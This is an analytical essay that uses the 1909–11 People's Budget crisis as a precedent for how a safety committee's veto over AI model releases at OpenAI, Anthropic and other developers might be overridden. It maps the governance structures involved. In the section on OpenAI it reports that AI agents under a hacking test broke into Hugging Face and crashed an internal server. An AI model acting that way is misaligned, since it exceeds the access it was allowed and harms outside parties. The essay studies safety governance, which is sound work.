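# The People's Budget crisis of 1909–11 as a precedent for overriding an AI developer's safety veto

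## The constitutional crisis and the companies compared

The People's Budget crisis was a conflict between the two houses of the British Parliament from 1909 to 1911. In November 1909 the unelected House of Lords rejected the annual budget of a Liberal government that had a large majority in the elected House of Commons. The Lords had the legal power to do this. Less than two years later, after two general elections and a threat to add hundreds of new members to the Lords, Parliament passed an Act that removed that power.

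OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have a safety body, meaning a committee, trust or officer charged with putting safety ahead of commercial aims. A safety body holds a safety veto if it can stop the training, release or use of an AI model. An override is any step that lets a decision go ahead although the veto holder has refused it or would refuse it. The events of 1909–11 are a well-documented override of a lawful veto, and so a possible precedent for what directors, founders, investors or staff might do to a safety body that blocked them. No published work seems to draw this comparison. It is an argument that relies on constitutional history for the crisis and, separately, on company documents and reporting for the companies.

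### Commons, Lords and Crown

In 1909 a British law needed the agreement of the Commons, the Lords and the Crown (the monarch in an official role). Voters chose only the Commons, and the party or alliance with a majority there formed the government. The members of the Lords, called peers, sat for life because they had inherited or received a title, or because they were senior bishops or judges. The Crown's part was mostly formal, and no monarch had refused assent to a bill since 1708. But the Crown could also, on the advice of ministers, create enough new peers to change the majority in the Lords.

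The general election of 1906 left the Liberals in control of the Commons and the Conservatives, whom contemporaries called Unionists, in control of the Lords. McLean, in *The 1909 budget and the destruction of the unwritten constitution*, counts 400 Liberal members of the Commons, 157 Unionists, 83 Irish nationalists and 30 from the Labour Party, which gave the Liberals a majority of 130 over all the others combined. The voting system favoured the Liberals, who won 60% of the seats with 49% of the vote, while the Unionists won 23% of the seats with 43% of the vote. In the Lords, the Unionists outnumbered the Liberals by 479 to 88, according to Baston (2016) in *The Balfour gambit failed altogether in 1906*.

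The peers used this majority selectively. As McLean recounts, they passed the Trade Disputes Act 1906, which protected trade unions from being sued and was probably the most radical measure of the period. They blocked bills on schools, pub licensing and the right of some men to vote in more than one place. Other bills never reached them. Ministers saw no point in proposing to end the Anglican Church's official status in Wales, since the Lords would certainly have rejected the bill. A veto can therefore have much of its effect without being used, and a count of formal refusals will understate that effect. The same caution applies when judging a safety body with no public record of stopping a model.

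By convention, the Lords did not change or block bills on tax and spending. A convention is a rule that politicians follow although no court enforces it. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* points out that this one did not exist in law.

### From the budget to the Parliament Act

- **29 April 1909:** David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), presented a budget that raised taxes on high incomes, alcohol and land.
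- **30 November 1909:** The Lords rejected it. H. H. Asquith, the prime minister, called a general election.
- **January 1910:** The Liberals lost their overall majority but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support.
- **28 April 1910:** The Lords passed the budget. They took the view, according to UK Parliament's *Constitutional crisis*, that it now had a popular mandate.
- **6 May 1910:** King Edward VII died and George V succeeded him.
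- **June to November 1910:** Leaders of the main parties met in a constitutional conference to look for a compromise, and failed.
- **December 1910:** A second general election gave the Liberals and the Unionists 272 seats each. The Liberals again governed with their allies.
- **10 August 1911:** The Lords passed the Parliament Bill by 131 votes to 114, under threat of a mass creation of peers. It became law later that month.

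The crisis involved two disputes. The first, over the budget, lasted a year and ended when the Lords gave way after an election. By then the government also wanted to abolish the Lords' veto, which took another fifteen months, a second election and a threat to create new peers. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*, the Lords lost the power to reject money bills and could only delay most others. An AI developer could face the same two kinds of dispute. Releasing one model over a safety body's objection is a smaller step than abolishing the body's power to object, and people who want the first may not want the second, at least at first.

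### Veto players

McLean and Nou, in *Why should we be beggars with the ballot in our hand?*, apply the concept of veto players to these years. Following the political scientist George Tsebelis, they define a veto player as an individual or group with the power to block a proposal. An institutional veto player holds that power by law, as the Lords did. A partisan veto player is a party or other group whose votes a proposal needs to pass, and it has this power only while its members vote together. The Irish Party became a partisan veto player after the January 1910 election, which left the Liberals and Unionists with about 41% of the seats each and the Irish Party with 12%. The Liberals could not pass a contested bill without Irish Party votes.

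In Tsebelis's framework, each veto player would accept some set of changes to the status quo. A change can pass only if every veto player would accept it, so the changes that can pass are the overlap between these sets, which Tsebelis calls the winset. Adding a veto player can only shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, and removing one does the reverse. An override is worth attempting when one player's refusal blocks a change that all the other veto players would accept.

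McLean and Nou also distinguish unconditional (or absolute) vetoes, which no one else can lawfully set aside, from conditional vetoes, which opponents can override by meeting some requirement. A US president's veto is normally conditional, because Congress can override it with enough votes, but it becomes absolute at the end of a session, when Congress has no time to do so. The Lords had an absolute veto over ordinary bills until 1911 and a conditional one afterwards.

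Money bills before 1911 are harder to classify. McLean and Nou, in a historical scheme they call crude, list the Commons as the only institutional veto player on finance from 1689 to 1911. This fits the convention that the Lords did not block money bills, but it doesn't account for their rejection of the budget. The Lords had always had a legal veto over finance and had refrained from using it. A classification based on habit will miss such a power until someone uses it.

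Nobody could lawfully override a refusal by the Lords, but the Crown could lawfully change the chamber's membership by creating peers. The Crown could also refuse to do so, which is why McLean and Nou count both Edward VII and George V as veto players. Both kings were reluctant to create peers for a Liberal government, and George V's terms forced the second election of 1910. A person whose help is needed to overcome a veto may therefore be able to keep it in place by refusing.

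### Boards, shares and safety bodies

A company's board of directors is the small group legally in charge of it. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can approve or stop any large decision. Shareholders own the company. They normally elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's founding document. They do not ordinarily vote on whether to release a product, so a majority who wanted a model released would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

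Shareholders usually vote in proportion to the shares they own, so one large owner can outvote thousands of small ones. A company may also issue several classes of shares. Shares within a class have identical rights, but some classes carry more votes per share than others. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that companies usually issue classes with different votes so they can sell shares to the public while a small group, most often the founders, keeps most of the votes. In 2025, 41% of the companies that listed on US stock markets had more than one class.

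Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company in November 2026, has five. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out their rights:

- **Class A** shares, the ones on sale to the public, have one vote each.
- **Class F** is a single share, in the hands of a company that the seven co-founders own, with 50.1% of the vote on general matters.
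- **Class T** is a single share whose holder elects a majority of the directors.
- **Class E** shares go to employees other than the founders and carry votes on certain limited matters only.
- **Class N** shares, which belong mainly to business partners, have no votes except where the law requires them.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI Group, OpenAI's commercial company. The directors of such a company must by law weigh a stated public purpose together with shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people materially affected by the company's conduct. These duties give a board legal protection for holding back a profitable model, but they do not require it to do so or give anyone outside the board a veto.

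Both companies also have a safety body. At OpenAI it is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI Group. The committee can require safety changes and halt a release even when a model falls within the company's risk thresholds, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported when OpenAI took its present form in October 2025. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and use their Class T share to choose four of the seven directors. It is less clear whether the trust could stop a particular model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not tell from the share-sale document who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous one.

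### Which parts correspond

The table pairs each participant in the crisis with its nearest counterpart at an AI developer. The pairings are based on procedural roles and do not imply who was right.

| In 1909–11 | At an AI developer | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | Safety body | Close for OpenAI's committee, which can refuse a release. Loose for Anthropic's trust, which chooses directors. |
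| Commons majority | The board, or the commercial owners (founders and investors) | Fairly close. They direct ordinary business and are the likeliest to want a refusal out of the way. |
| Voters | Shareholders, or staff | Loose. Shareholders have money at stake and unequal votes. Staff have little or no vote but can leave. |
| Crown | Whoever can change the safety body's membership | Close in method, since new members can make a new majority. Loose at Anthropic, where the trustees choose their own successors. |

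The voters are the weakest match. Britain in 1906 was not a full democracy, as Baston notes, and women could not vote in parliamentary elections. But the electorate stood outside both houses and could judge between them, and Anthropic has no comparable group. On general matters, the founders' 50.1% outweighs all the public's votes combined, so the people who most resemble the voters are also among those who most resemble the Commons majority. An appeal to those voters would therefore not settle much.

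The companies differ in who holds the equivalent of the Crown's power to create peers. At OpenAI, the non-profit controls membership. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in government AI testing, would join both its board and the Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic the trustees elect new trustees, as if only peers could have created peers. This would rule out a threat like the one Asquith's government made to the Lords, to have new peers created, unless outsiders have some other power over the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post from shortly before the share sale, loops (2026) noted that the trust's governing agreement was not public and presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

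A company's board can be in the position of either the Commons or the Lords. If directors want to release a model and a safety committee refuses, the board is in the position of the Commons. In November 2023 OpenAI's board was in the position of the Lords. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so it would be wrong to count the episode as the override of a safety veto. It does show that people with no vote on the board's membership were able to reverse a decision the board had the legal power to make.

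The same people can also play both parts. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, every director of the Foundation except the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was also to sit on the board of OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board as non-voting observers. Most of the directors who would have to defend a refusal by the committee therefore also direct the business it would delay. In 1909 a peer could not sit in the Commons, and party divided the two houses even more sharply. At Anthropic the overlap takes another form, because a board that defied the trust would be defying the body that elects most of its members and can remove those it elects.

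## The House of Lords' veto and the rejection of the budget

The convention against the Lords blocking taxes was not legally binding, and politicians disagreed about what it covered, partly because nobody had tested it on a whole year's budget.

### The convention on finance

The convention grew out of claims the Commons made under Charles II. In 1671 they resolved that the Lords ought not to alter the rate of a tax. In 1678 they resolved that grants of money to the Crown were the gift of the Commons alone, that bills for such grants must begin in the Commons, and that the Lords ought not to change them. These resolutions were one house's claims about the rights of the other and had no legal force. They dealt with changes to a tax bill but left open whether the Lords could reject one outright.

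In 1860 the Lords rejected a bill from William Gladstone, then Chancellor, that would have made newspapers cheaper by abolishing the duty on paper. Governments at that time put different taxes into separate bills, so the Lords could reject one without blocking the others. In 1861 Gladstone put the abolition of the duty into a single bill with the year's other taxes, and the Lords passed it. Later Chancellors also used a single bill.

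It therefore mattered whether the Lords could amend a finance bill. The Spectator (1909), a weekly magazine, argued in July that they could. In its view, the Commons was right that the Lords may not alter a tax, but wrong to conclude that they may not alter a bill containing taxes. Most authorities disagreed. Bercow (2010), in *The Parliament Act of 1911*, a lecture he gave as Speaker of the Commons, reports their tentative conclusion that the Lords could reject a budget but not amend it, which left the peers with only the most drastic form of their power.

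Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister who by then belonged to no party, thought the Lords' long restraint proved less than the government supposed. Hansard's *Finance Bill*, the official record of the Lords debate on 24 November 1909, records his reasons. Before the electoral reform of 1832, the peers and their class had in practice controlled the Commons, which was therefore unlikely to send up a budget they would want to reject. After 1832, the Lords had made an exception to their restraint in 1860. Rosebery also suspected that the peers let through his own government's unwelcome budget in 1894 because they expected an election to put their friends back in charge of finance before long. On this account, the Lords had rarely had a reason to reject a budget without also having an easier remedy.

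The government had also been inconsistent. In March 1908 the Lord Chancellor, a member of the cabinet, told the peers they had "the most ample powers" to throw out money bills. When the Unionist Lord Salisbury read this back to him, the Lord Chancellor replied that a bill supplying the whole year's revenue was different from a separate money bill. The distinction is reasonable, because a government can function without one particular tax. But Salisbury complained that Liberals had always denied it until that week.

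### What the budget taxed

From 1907, as McLean describes, a depression cut tax receipts while two large costs were rising. The Liberals had introduced the first old-age pensions, and the navy was building battleships faster, to Unionist cries of "We want eight, and we won't wait". Bercow puts the extra revenue in the budget at £16 million. The parties had each wanted some of the spending, and their quarrel was largely over who should pay for it. Many Unionists wanted tariffs on imports. Lloyd George chose the taxes below. (A pound had 20 shillings and a shilling had 12 pence.)

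| Tax | Main change |
|---|---|
| Income tax | Standard rate up from 1 shilling to 1 shilling and 2 pence in the pound, or from 5% to 5.8%. Earned incomes up to £2,000 stayed at 3.75%. |
| Supertax | A further 2.5% for people with more than £5,000 a year, on the part of their income above £3,000 |
| Death duties | Higher rates on estates worth more than £5,000, up to 15% on the largest |
| Increment value duty | 20% of any rise in the value of land after April 1909, due when the land changed hands |
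| Undeveloped land duty | A halfpenny in the pound each year, about 0.2% of the land's value |
| Reversion duty | 10% of a landlord's gain when a long lease ended |
| Mineral rights duty | 5% of the income from mineral rights |
| Other duties | Increases on spirits, tobacco and pub licences, and new charges on petrol and cars |

The land duties were expected to raise the least money of the main measures, McLean notes, but they angered the Lords the most. The state had to value the country's land before it could charge them, and landowners expected heavier taxes to follow the valuation. Lord Cromer, who owned no land and approved of the higher income tax, thought the land clauses were meant less to raise revenue than to prepare for socialist changes in land ownership.

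### Liberal bills in the Lords, 1906–08

The peers had already spent three years frustrating the government. In 1906 they altered its Education Bill so heavily that ministers abandoned it, and in 1908 they rejected the Licensing Bill, which would have reduced the number of pubs. In the debate on 25 November 1909, recorded in Hansard's *Finance Bill*, Lord Lucas, a junior war minister, counted seven Liberal bills killed in four years, including the budget that the Lords were about to reject. Education, licensing and the budget had each been the main work of a session, so rejecting the budget would mean the peers had wasted three sessions out of four. Lucas said the Lords had not rejected one Conservative measure over the last four Liberal parliaments and the years between them. Another Liberal peer, Lord Pentland, believed they had substantially altered only one Conservative government bill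 since 1864, according to The Spectator of 27 November 1909.

Lucas and Pentland were ministers arguing a case, so their figures need care. A Conservative government would tend to write bills that a Conservative house liked, so the low count does not prove that the peers applied a double standard. The peers had also passed the radical Trade Disputes Act. But whatever their motives, they checked only one of the two parties that could form a government.

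Lloyd George made the same point when a Conservative called the Lords the "watchdog of the constitution". He replied that the House was "Mr Balfour's poodle", as UK Parliament's *Mr Balfour's poodle* recounts. In his view, the Lords served Arthur Balfour, who led the Conservative opposition in the Commons, rather than guarding the constitution against both parties.

At first, the peers' selective use of the veto did them little harm. In 1907 the Commons spent three days debating a government motion on their own supremacy, and Bercow says that nothing changed as a result. The Liberals then lost eight by-elections in 1908. Salisbury could argue that the public had turned against the Education Bill once they had time to consider it, and that the Lords had been right to wait.

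### The case for rejection

The Commons passed the budget on 4 November 1909 by 379 votes to 149, as the division list in Hansard's *Finance Bill* shows. UK Parliament's page dates the vote to 25 November, but Hansard's index, *Commons Sitting of 4 November 1909*, confirms the earlier date, and The Spectator printed the result on 6 November. The Spectator reported only two Liberals and one Irish nationalist among the opponents.

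On 16 November Lord Lansdowne, who led the Unionist peers, gave notice of a motion that the House was "not justified in giving its consent" to the bill until it had been "submitted to the judgment of the country" (Hansard, 16 November 1909). According to The Spectator of 27 November 1909, he opened his case on 22 November by saying that the Lords plainly could reject the bill, and that the question was whether they ought to.

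The Unionists based their argument on the contents of the budget, which set up a permanent system of land valuation and brought back, as taxes, much of the licensing policy that the Lords had rejected a year earlier. Lord Ashbourne called it "a variety of Bills tacked on to a Finance Bill". The Unionists reasoned that if the Lords could never reject a finance bill, and ministers could put almost anything into one, the Lords would soon have no say over anything. Gladstone himself had warned in 1861 that if the Commons misused finance bills in this way, the peers might be right to assert all their privileges.

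The Unionists also denied that the government had a mandate. They accepted that voters in 1906 had chosen free trade over tariffs but, as Bercow says, not much else. They regarded the budget as a social revolution that nobody had voted for. Salisbury insisted that the Lords made only "a very moderate claim". He said they wanted no absolute veto, only that "the country shall decide between us" if the Commons insisted on a measure the peers could not approve. He thought a party that believed in the people should have welcomed this.

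They also rejected Rosebery's advice to let the budget pass and wait for voters to dislike it. Lord Curzon replied that the budget created administrative machinery that would be very hard to dismantle, according to a cable from London in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Lord Ridley said the Lords would be behaving like a party house if they passed a bad bill because it might help the Conservatives at the next election. Ashbourne asked, "If the House of Lords does not act now, will it ever act?", questioning what the veto was for if the peers would not use it on a measure they considered revolutionary.

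### Forcing an election

The Lords had no power to call an election, but they could bring one about by rejecting the budget, because a government cannot go on for long without legal authority to collect its taxes. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a Unionist former minister (not the party's leader, Arthur Balfour), explained that when the Lords reject an ordinary bill, the law stays as it was and the government carries on, but when they reject a budget, there is no existing position to fall back on. Lucas said that the army had probably already spent half or more of its money for the year, on the assumption that the taxes would follow. The Lords themselves had passed the Appropriation Act, which authorised the spending, and were now refusing the means to pay for it.

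According to McLean, the government would otherwise not have had to face the voters until 1912. By rejecting budgets, the Lords could therefore shorten the life of any government they disliked, and they disliked only Liberal ones. Lucas calculated that Salisbury's principle, applied to every major bill the Lords had opposed, would already have required three elections in four years. Under that principle, parliaments would last seven years when the Conservatives governed but only one under the Liberals.

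An election was also a poor way to put a single question to voters. Rosebery would gladly have voted for a referendum on the budget if Britain had had a procedure for one. He warned that in a general election voters would judge the budget together with the hereditary House of Lords, and that the Lords would be the easier target.

### The peers who warned against it

Several of the strongest warnings against rejecting the budget came from peers who hated it. Rosebery thought the budget threatened the sources of national power, but he told the Unionists that they were "playing for too heavy a stake", because they were risking the second chamber and, with it, the last barrier to Irish self-government. He also said that the Lords would be doing exactly what their enemies wanted. Some asked what use the House was if it could not vote according to its convictions. He answered that it had great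 power even if it did not always do so.

Balfour of Burleigh thought the Lords had more to lose than to gain from the election. A victory would be temporary, because the conflict with the Commons would return, while a defeat would permanently damage their position. He believed they were walking into a trap. In McLean's slightly different reading of the evidence, Lloyd George and his ally Winston Churchill probably did not set out to provoke the Lords, but by October 1909 Lloyd George was deliberately goading them.

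Cromer made the most exact prediction, recorded in Hansard for 23 November 1909, that rejection would "almost oblige even the most moderate members" of the Liberal Party to campaign for a change in the Lords' functions as well as their membership. He and Rosebery abstained, and the Archbishop of Canterbury said that he and many other bishops would do the same. According to The Spectator, the Archbishop of York decided to vote for the government because the budget did not seem bad enough to justify the unprecedented step of rejecting it.

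On 30 November the Lords carried Lansdowne's motion by 350 to 75. Lord Crewe, closing for the government, had told them that ministers would now have to obtain "guarantees, fenced about and guarded by the force of statute", according to The Spectator of 4 December 1909. Two days after the vote Asquith moved a resolution in the Commons that the Lords had exceeded their rights.

### Motive, cause and the safety veto

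The Liberals wanted to curb the Lords well before the budget. Asquith's predecessor, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, had prepared plans to restrict the veto, according to UK Parliament, and Bercow traces the contest back to the result of the 1906 election. But the government lacked an issue that could win an election. It could survive the loss of a schools bill, and many voters did not much mind. When the Lords rejected the budget, they stopped the government's core business, so ministers had to respond. The rejection also broke a convention, so ministers could present an attack on the Lords' powers as a defence of the constitution. Murray (2009), in *The 'People's Budget' A Century On*, thinks the budget is probably remembered more for this rejection than for its taxes.

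Patience might not have saved the veto, because the Irish Party wanted it gone whatever happened to the budget, and a later Liberal government might have found another occasion to remove it. Still, Cromer's prediction was specific and came a week before the vote, and the government's actions began to confirm it almost at once.

If the same mechanism operates at an AI developer, a safety body that rarely or never refuses will probably keep its formal powers, since nobody gains much by removing a veto that does not get in their way. But executives, investors and customers will start to plan on its consent. After enough years they may treat that consent as a convention, and the first refusal will then look like a breach of the rules even if the company's documents clearly allow it. The Lords had the legal right to reject the budget in 1909, but that right did not protect them. A long record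 of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a safety veto would survive being used. The evidence would be stronger if the company had changed, delayed or dropped models because it expected a refusal.

Refusing a flagship model should be much more dangerous for a safety body than refusing a minor product. The company can do without the minor product, but it will have spent heavily on the flagship in the expectation of revenue, and it may have no comfortable fallback while rivals release theirs. Directors who had tolerated earlier refusals would then have a reason to act, as Cromer's moderate Liberals did. If this mechanism holds, the argument would move quickly from whether the model is safe to whether the body should have a veto at all. Calling the refusal conditional might not help much. The Lords said they were only referring the budget to the voters and kept their word by passing it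 after the election, but their opponents still went on to attack the veto.

A safety body has no party, which should make it harder to accuse of partisanship. It could still gain that reputation if it stopped only one team's models or if its objections always suited one faction among the directors. Applying the same published test to every model would weaken the accusation. Members without a financial stake also have an advantage over the peers, many of whom owned the land that the budget taxed.

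A safety body can partly control when it objects. Lucas told the Lords that if they objected to the government's finances, they should have stopped the spending bill earlier in the year, before the money was committed. Similarly, a safety body could object before an expensive training run, when a refusal costs the company less and fewer people have a reason to overturn it. But some dangers appear only when the finished model is tested, and the body would then have to use its veto when the precedent suggests the veto is most vulnerable.

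## Who can stop a model release at an AI developer

Before a model is released, someone has to assess its dangers and someone has to decide whether to go ahead. Companies differ in whether anyone else can then stop the release, and in which document gives them that power. A safety body can object at a given stage only if the company's procedures require the model to be submitted to it then.

A company can give a safety body a veto in two ways. It can require the body's approval before a release, or it can let the body halt a release that would otherwise go ahead. The Lords had the first kind of veto, so ministers had to win their approval for a bill. A body with only the second kind has a harder job, because the release goes ahead if it does nothing. It has to learn of the danger in time and then act against colleagues who are ready to launch.

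### OpenAI

Before OpenAI releases a model, its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group does this under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. As Stokel-Walker explains, the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

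OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can still stop a model release. This power is set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. The attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in California, including the OpenAI Foundation, and he agreed not to object to the company's restructuring in return for several promises. One is that the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, even over models within the company's risk thresholds. The committee could therefore refuse a release even if Altman had followed the Preparedness Framework exactly.

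Three other documents support this power. In September 2024 the non-profit's board passed a resolution that put the committee in charge of overseeing safety practices in the development and deployment of models. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group was to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, or charter, allows directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can outperform people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

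This rule is stricter than the usual balancing duty in a public benefit corporation. A director of OpenAI Group could not lawfully vote to release a risky model on the ground that a delay would cost shareholders money. The director could still argue for an override by saying that the release would benefit humanity, for instance because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

It is unclear whether every release needs the committee's approval or the committee only has the option of stepping in. The words "approval right" suggest that approval is required, as does court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, who spoke of requests for data that came before a "final review". But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the wording of the contract.

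The committee also depends on other people for information and staff. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, its chair receives everything regularly sent to the company's board, plus anything else the board receives about safety. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That would be difficult for a few part-time directors without staff, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for them. The Foundation can remedy this, because OpenAI Group must supply the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

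Some dangers arise before anyone proposes a release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not have to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could arguably have stopped the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. Staff made the decisions that mattered, well below the level at which the committee or even the chief executive would consider a release.

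### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, builds the company's procedure around a Risk Report. Staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually some outside experts, look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards. The policy therefore does not ordinarily require the trust's approval or give the trust the power to halt those plans.

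The officer may have a kind of veto over releases, since the policy lists approving deployment decisions among the officer's duties. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and the officer, unlike a peer, does not hold the position for life.

Anthropic may justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, so its own adds relatively little. The policy calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in the decision, the procedure changes, and the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Either can then block the report by refusing or doing nothing, much as either house of Parliament could block a bill in 1909.

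A veto makes sense here, because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous, and its executives are badly placed to judge that argument impartially. However, the condition that triggers the veto is loosely worded. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that took effect in February 2026, describes joint approval as necessary when a decision rests partly on marginal risk. The wording in force since July, "major role", seems to set a higher bar, but the policy does not say who decides whether a case meets it. The chief executive and the officer approve the reports, so they would presumably consider that question first.

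The veto also applies to reports, not releases. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its policy expressly does not tie the reports to new models. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the joint approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. It seems the company could therefore release a model between reports without a vote by the board or the trust, even if the case for releasing it relied on what rivals were doing.

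Anthropic (2026) amended the policy in April to let the trust also request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. The executives will ordinarily have made their decision by then. A critical review might embarrass them into changing it but could not force them to.

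The policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must delay until its own measures match theirs. In any other case the company may pause but does not have to. This is not a veto, because the people who want to release a model are the same people who would have to decide to pause.

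Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports further steps described in Anthropic's share-sale filing. The Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee this process. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee has no separate role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so any power it has to stop a release would have to come from the board.

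The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The joint approval of certain Risk Reports fits that description. Otherwise the trust would have to work through the directors it chooses, and their majority is less secure than it looks. In early October 2026, as loops noted, one of the four board seats filled by the trust was vacant. The chief executive could break a tie on the board, so a release would have gone ahead if the three directors chosen by the trust had opposed it and the other three had supported it.

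Sharma wants companies to decide in advance who may override a pause and to record that person's reasons before the release. He also proposes that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. This would answer Lord Lucas's complaint that the Lords had objected too late, after ministers had committed the money. A company that has budgeted for a delay has less reason to treat it as an emergency.

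### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The frameworks that these three companies published in 2025 keep the release decision inside management.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case. The people who give this approval work for the company that wants the release.

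Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, staff rate a model's risk before and after safeguards and send a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance. Those executives, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework gives the release decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta has committed not to release a model it rates as high risk, and to stop developing one it rates as critical risk. Nobody in the company is well placed to overrule its leaders, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

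Google and Meta have since promised some independent oversight. On 29 September 2026 they signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* does not list Microsoft among the signatories. The accord includes oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. But it creates no public authority that could demand access or impose penalties (Vellante, 2026, *The AI control gap*), and the companies joined by choice (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). In the terms of 1909, the accord is at most the beginning of a convention, and nobody has tested it yet.

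### How hard each power is to remove

Some of these powers would be much easier to take away than others. The table ranks their legal forms, starting with the weakest.

| Legal form | Example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing. The person who decides can ignore it. |
| Company policy | The trust's approval of some Risk Reports at Anthropic | A change of policy, which at Anthropic means a board vote after consulting the trust |
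| Board committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | A vote of the board that created it |
| Right in the charter | The trust's right to elect directors at Anthropic | Votes of the board and the shareholders, usually including the holder of the right |
| Undertaking to a public authority | OpenAI's memorandum with California | The authority's written agreement |

In a well-known case, Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, went against the advice of its AI ethics board. Axon had set up the board of outside experts in 2018, and in 2019 it followed their recommendation not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced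 that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had opposed. The board objected publicly. Within days nine of its twelve members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

Smith disregarded the vote against the trial, and he needed nobody's permission to do so. The resignations and the public criticism seem to have had more effect, although their effects are hard to separate. Advisers can therefore penalize a company that ignores them, but in this case most of the board resigned over a single dispute. This method also depends on the dispute becoming public, and an adviser bound by confidentiality might not be able to disclose it.

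A published policy is somewhat more binding than advice, at least in California. Under SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, a developer writes its own safety plan and faces penalties for breaking it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the law's requirement was a very low floor, because a company can choose its plan and change it as needed. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, that document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. The advisory group's role thus remains in the Preparedness Framework, where ignoring it may carry no penalty.

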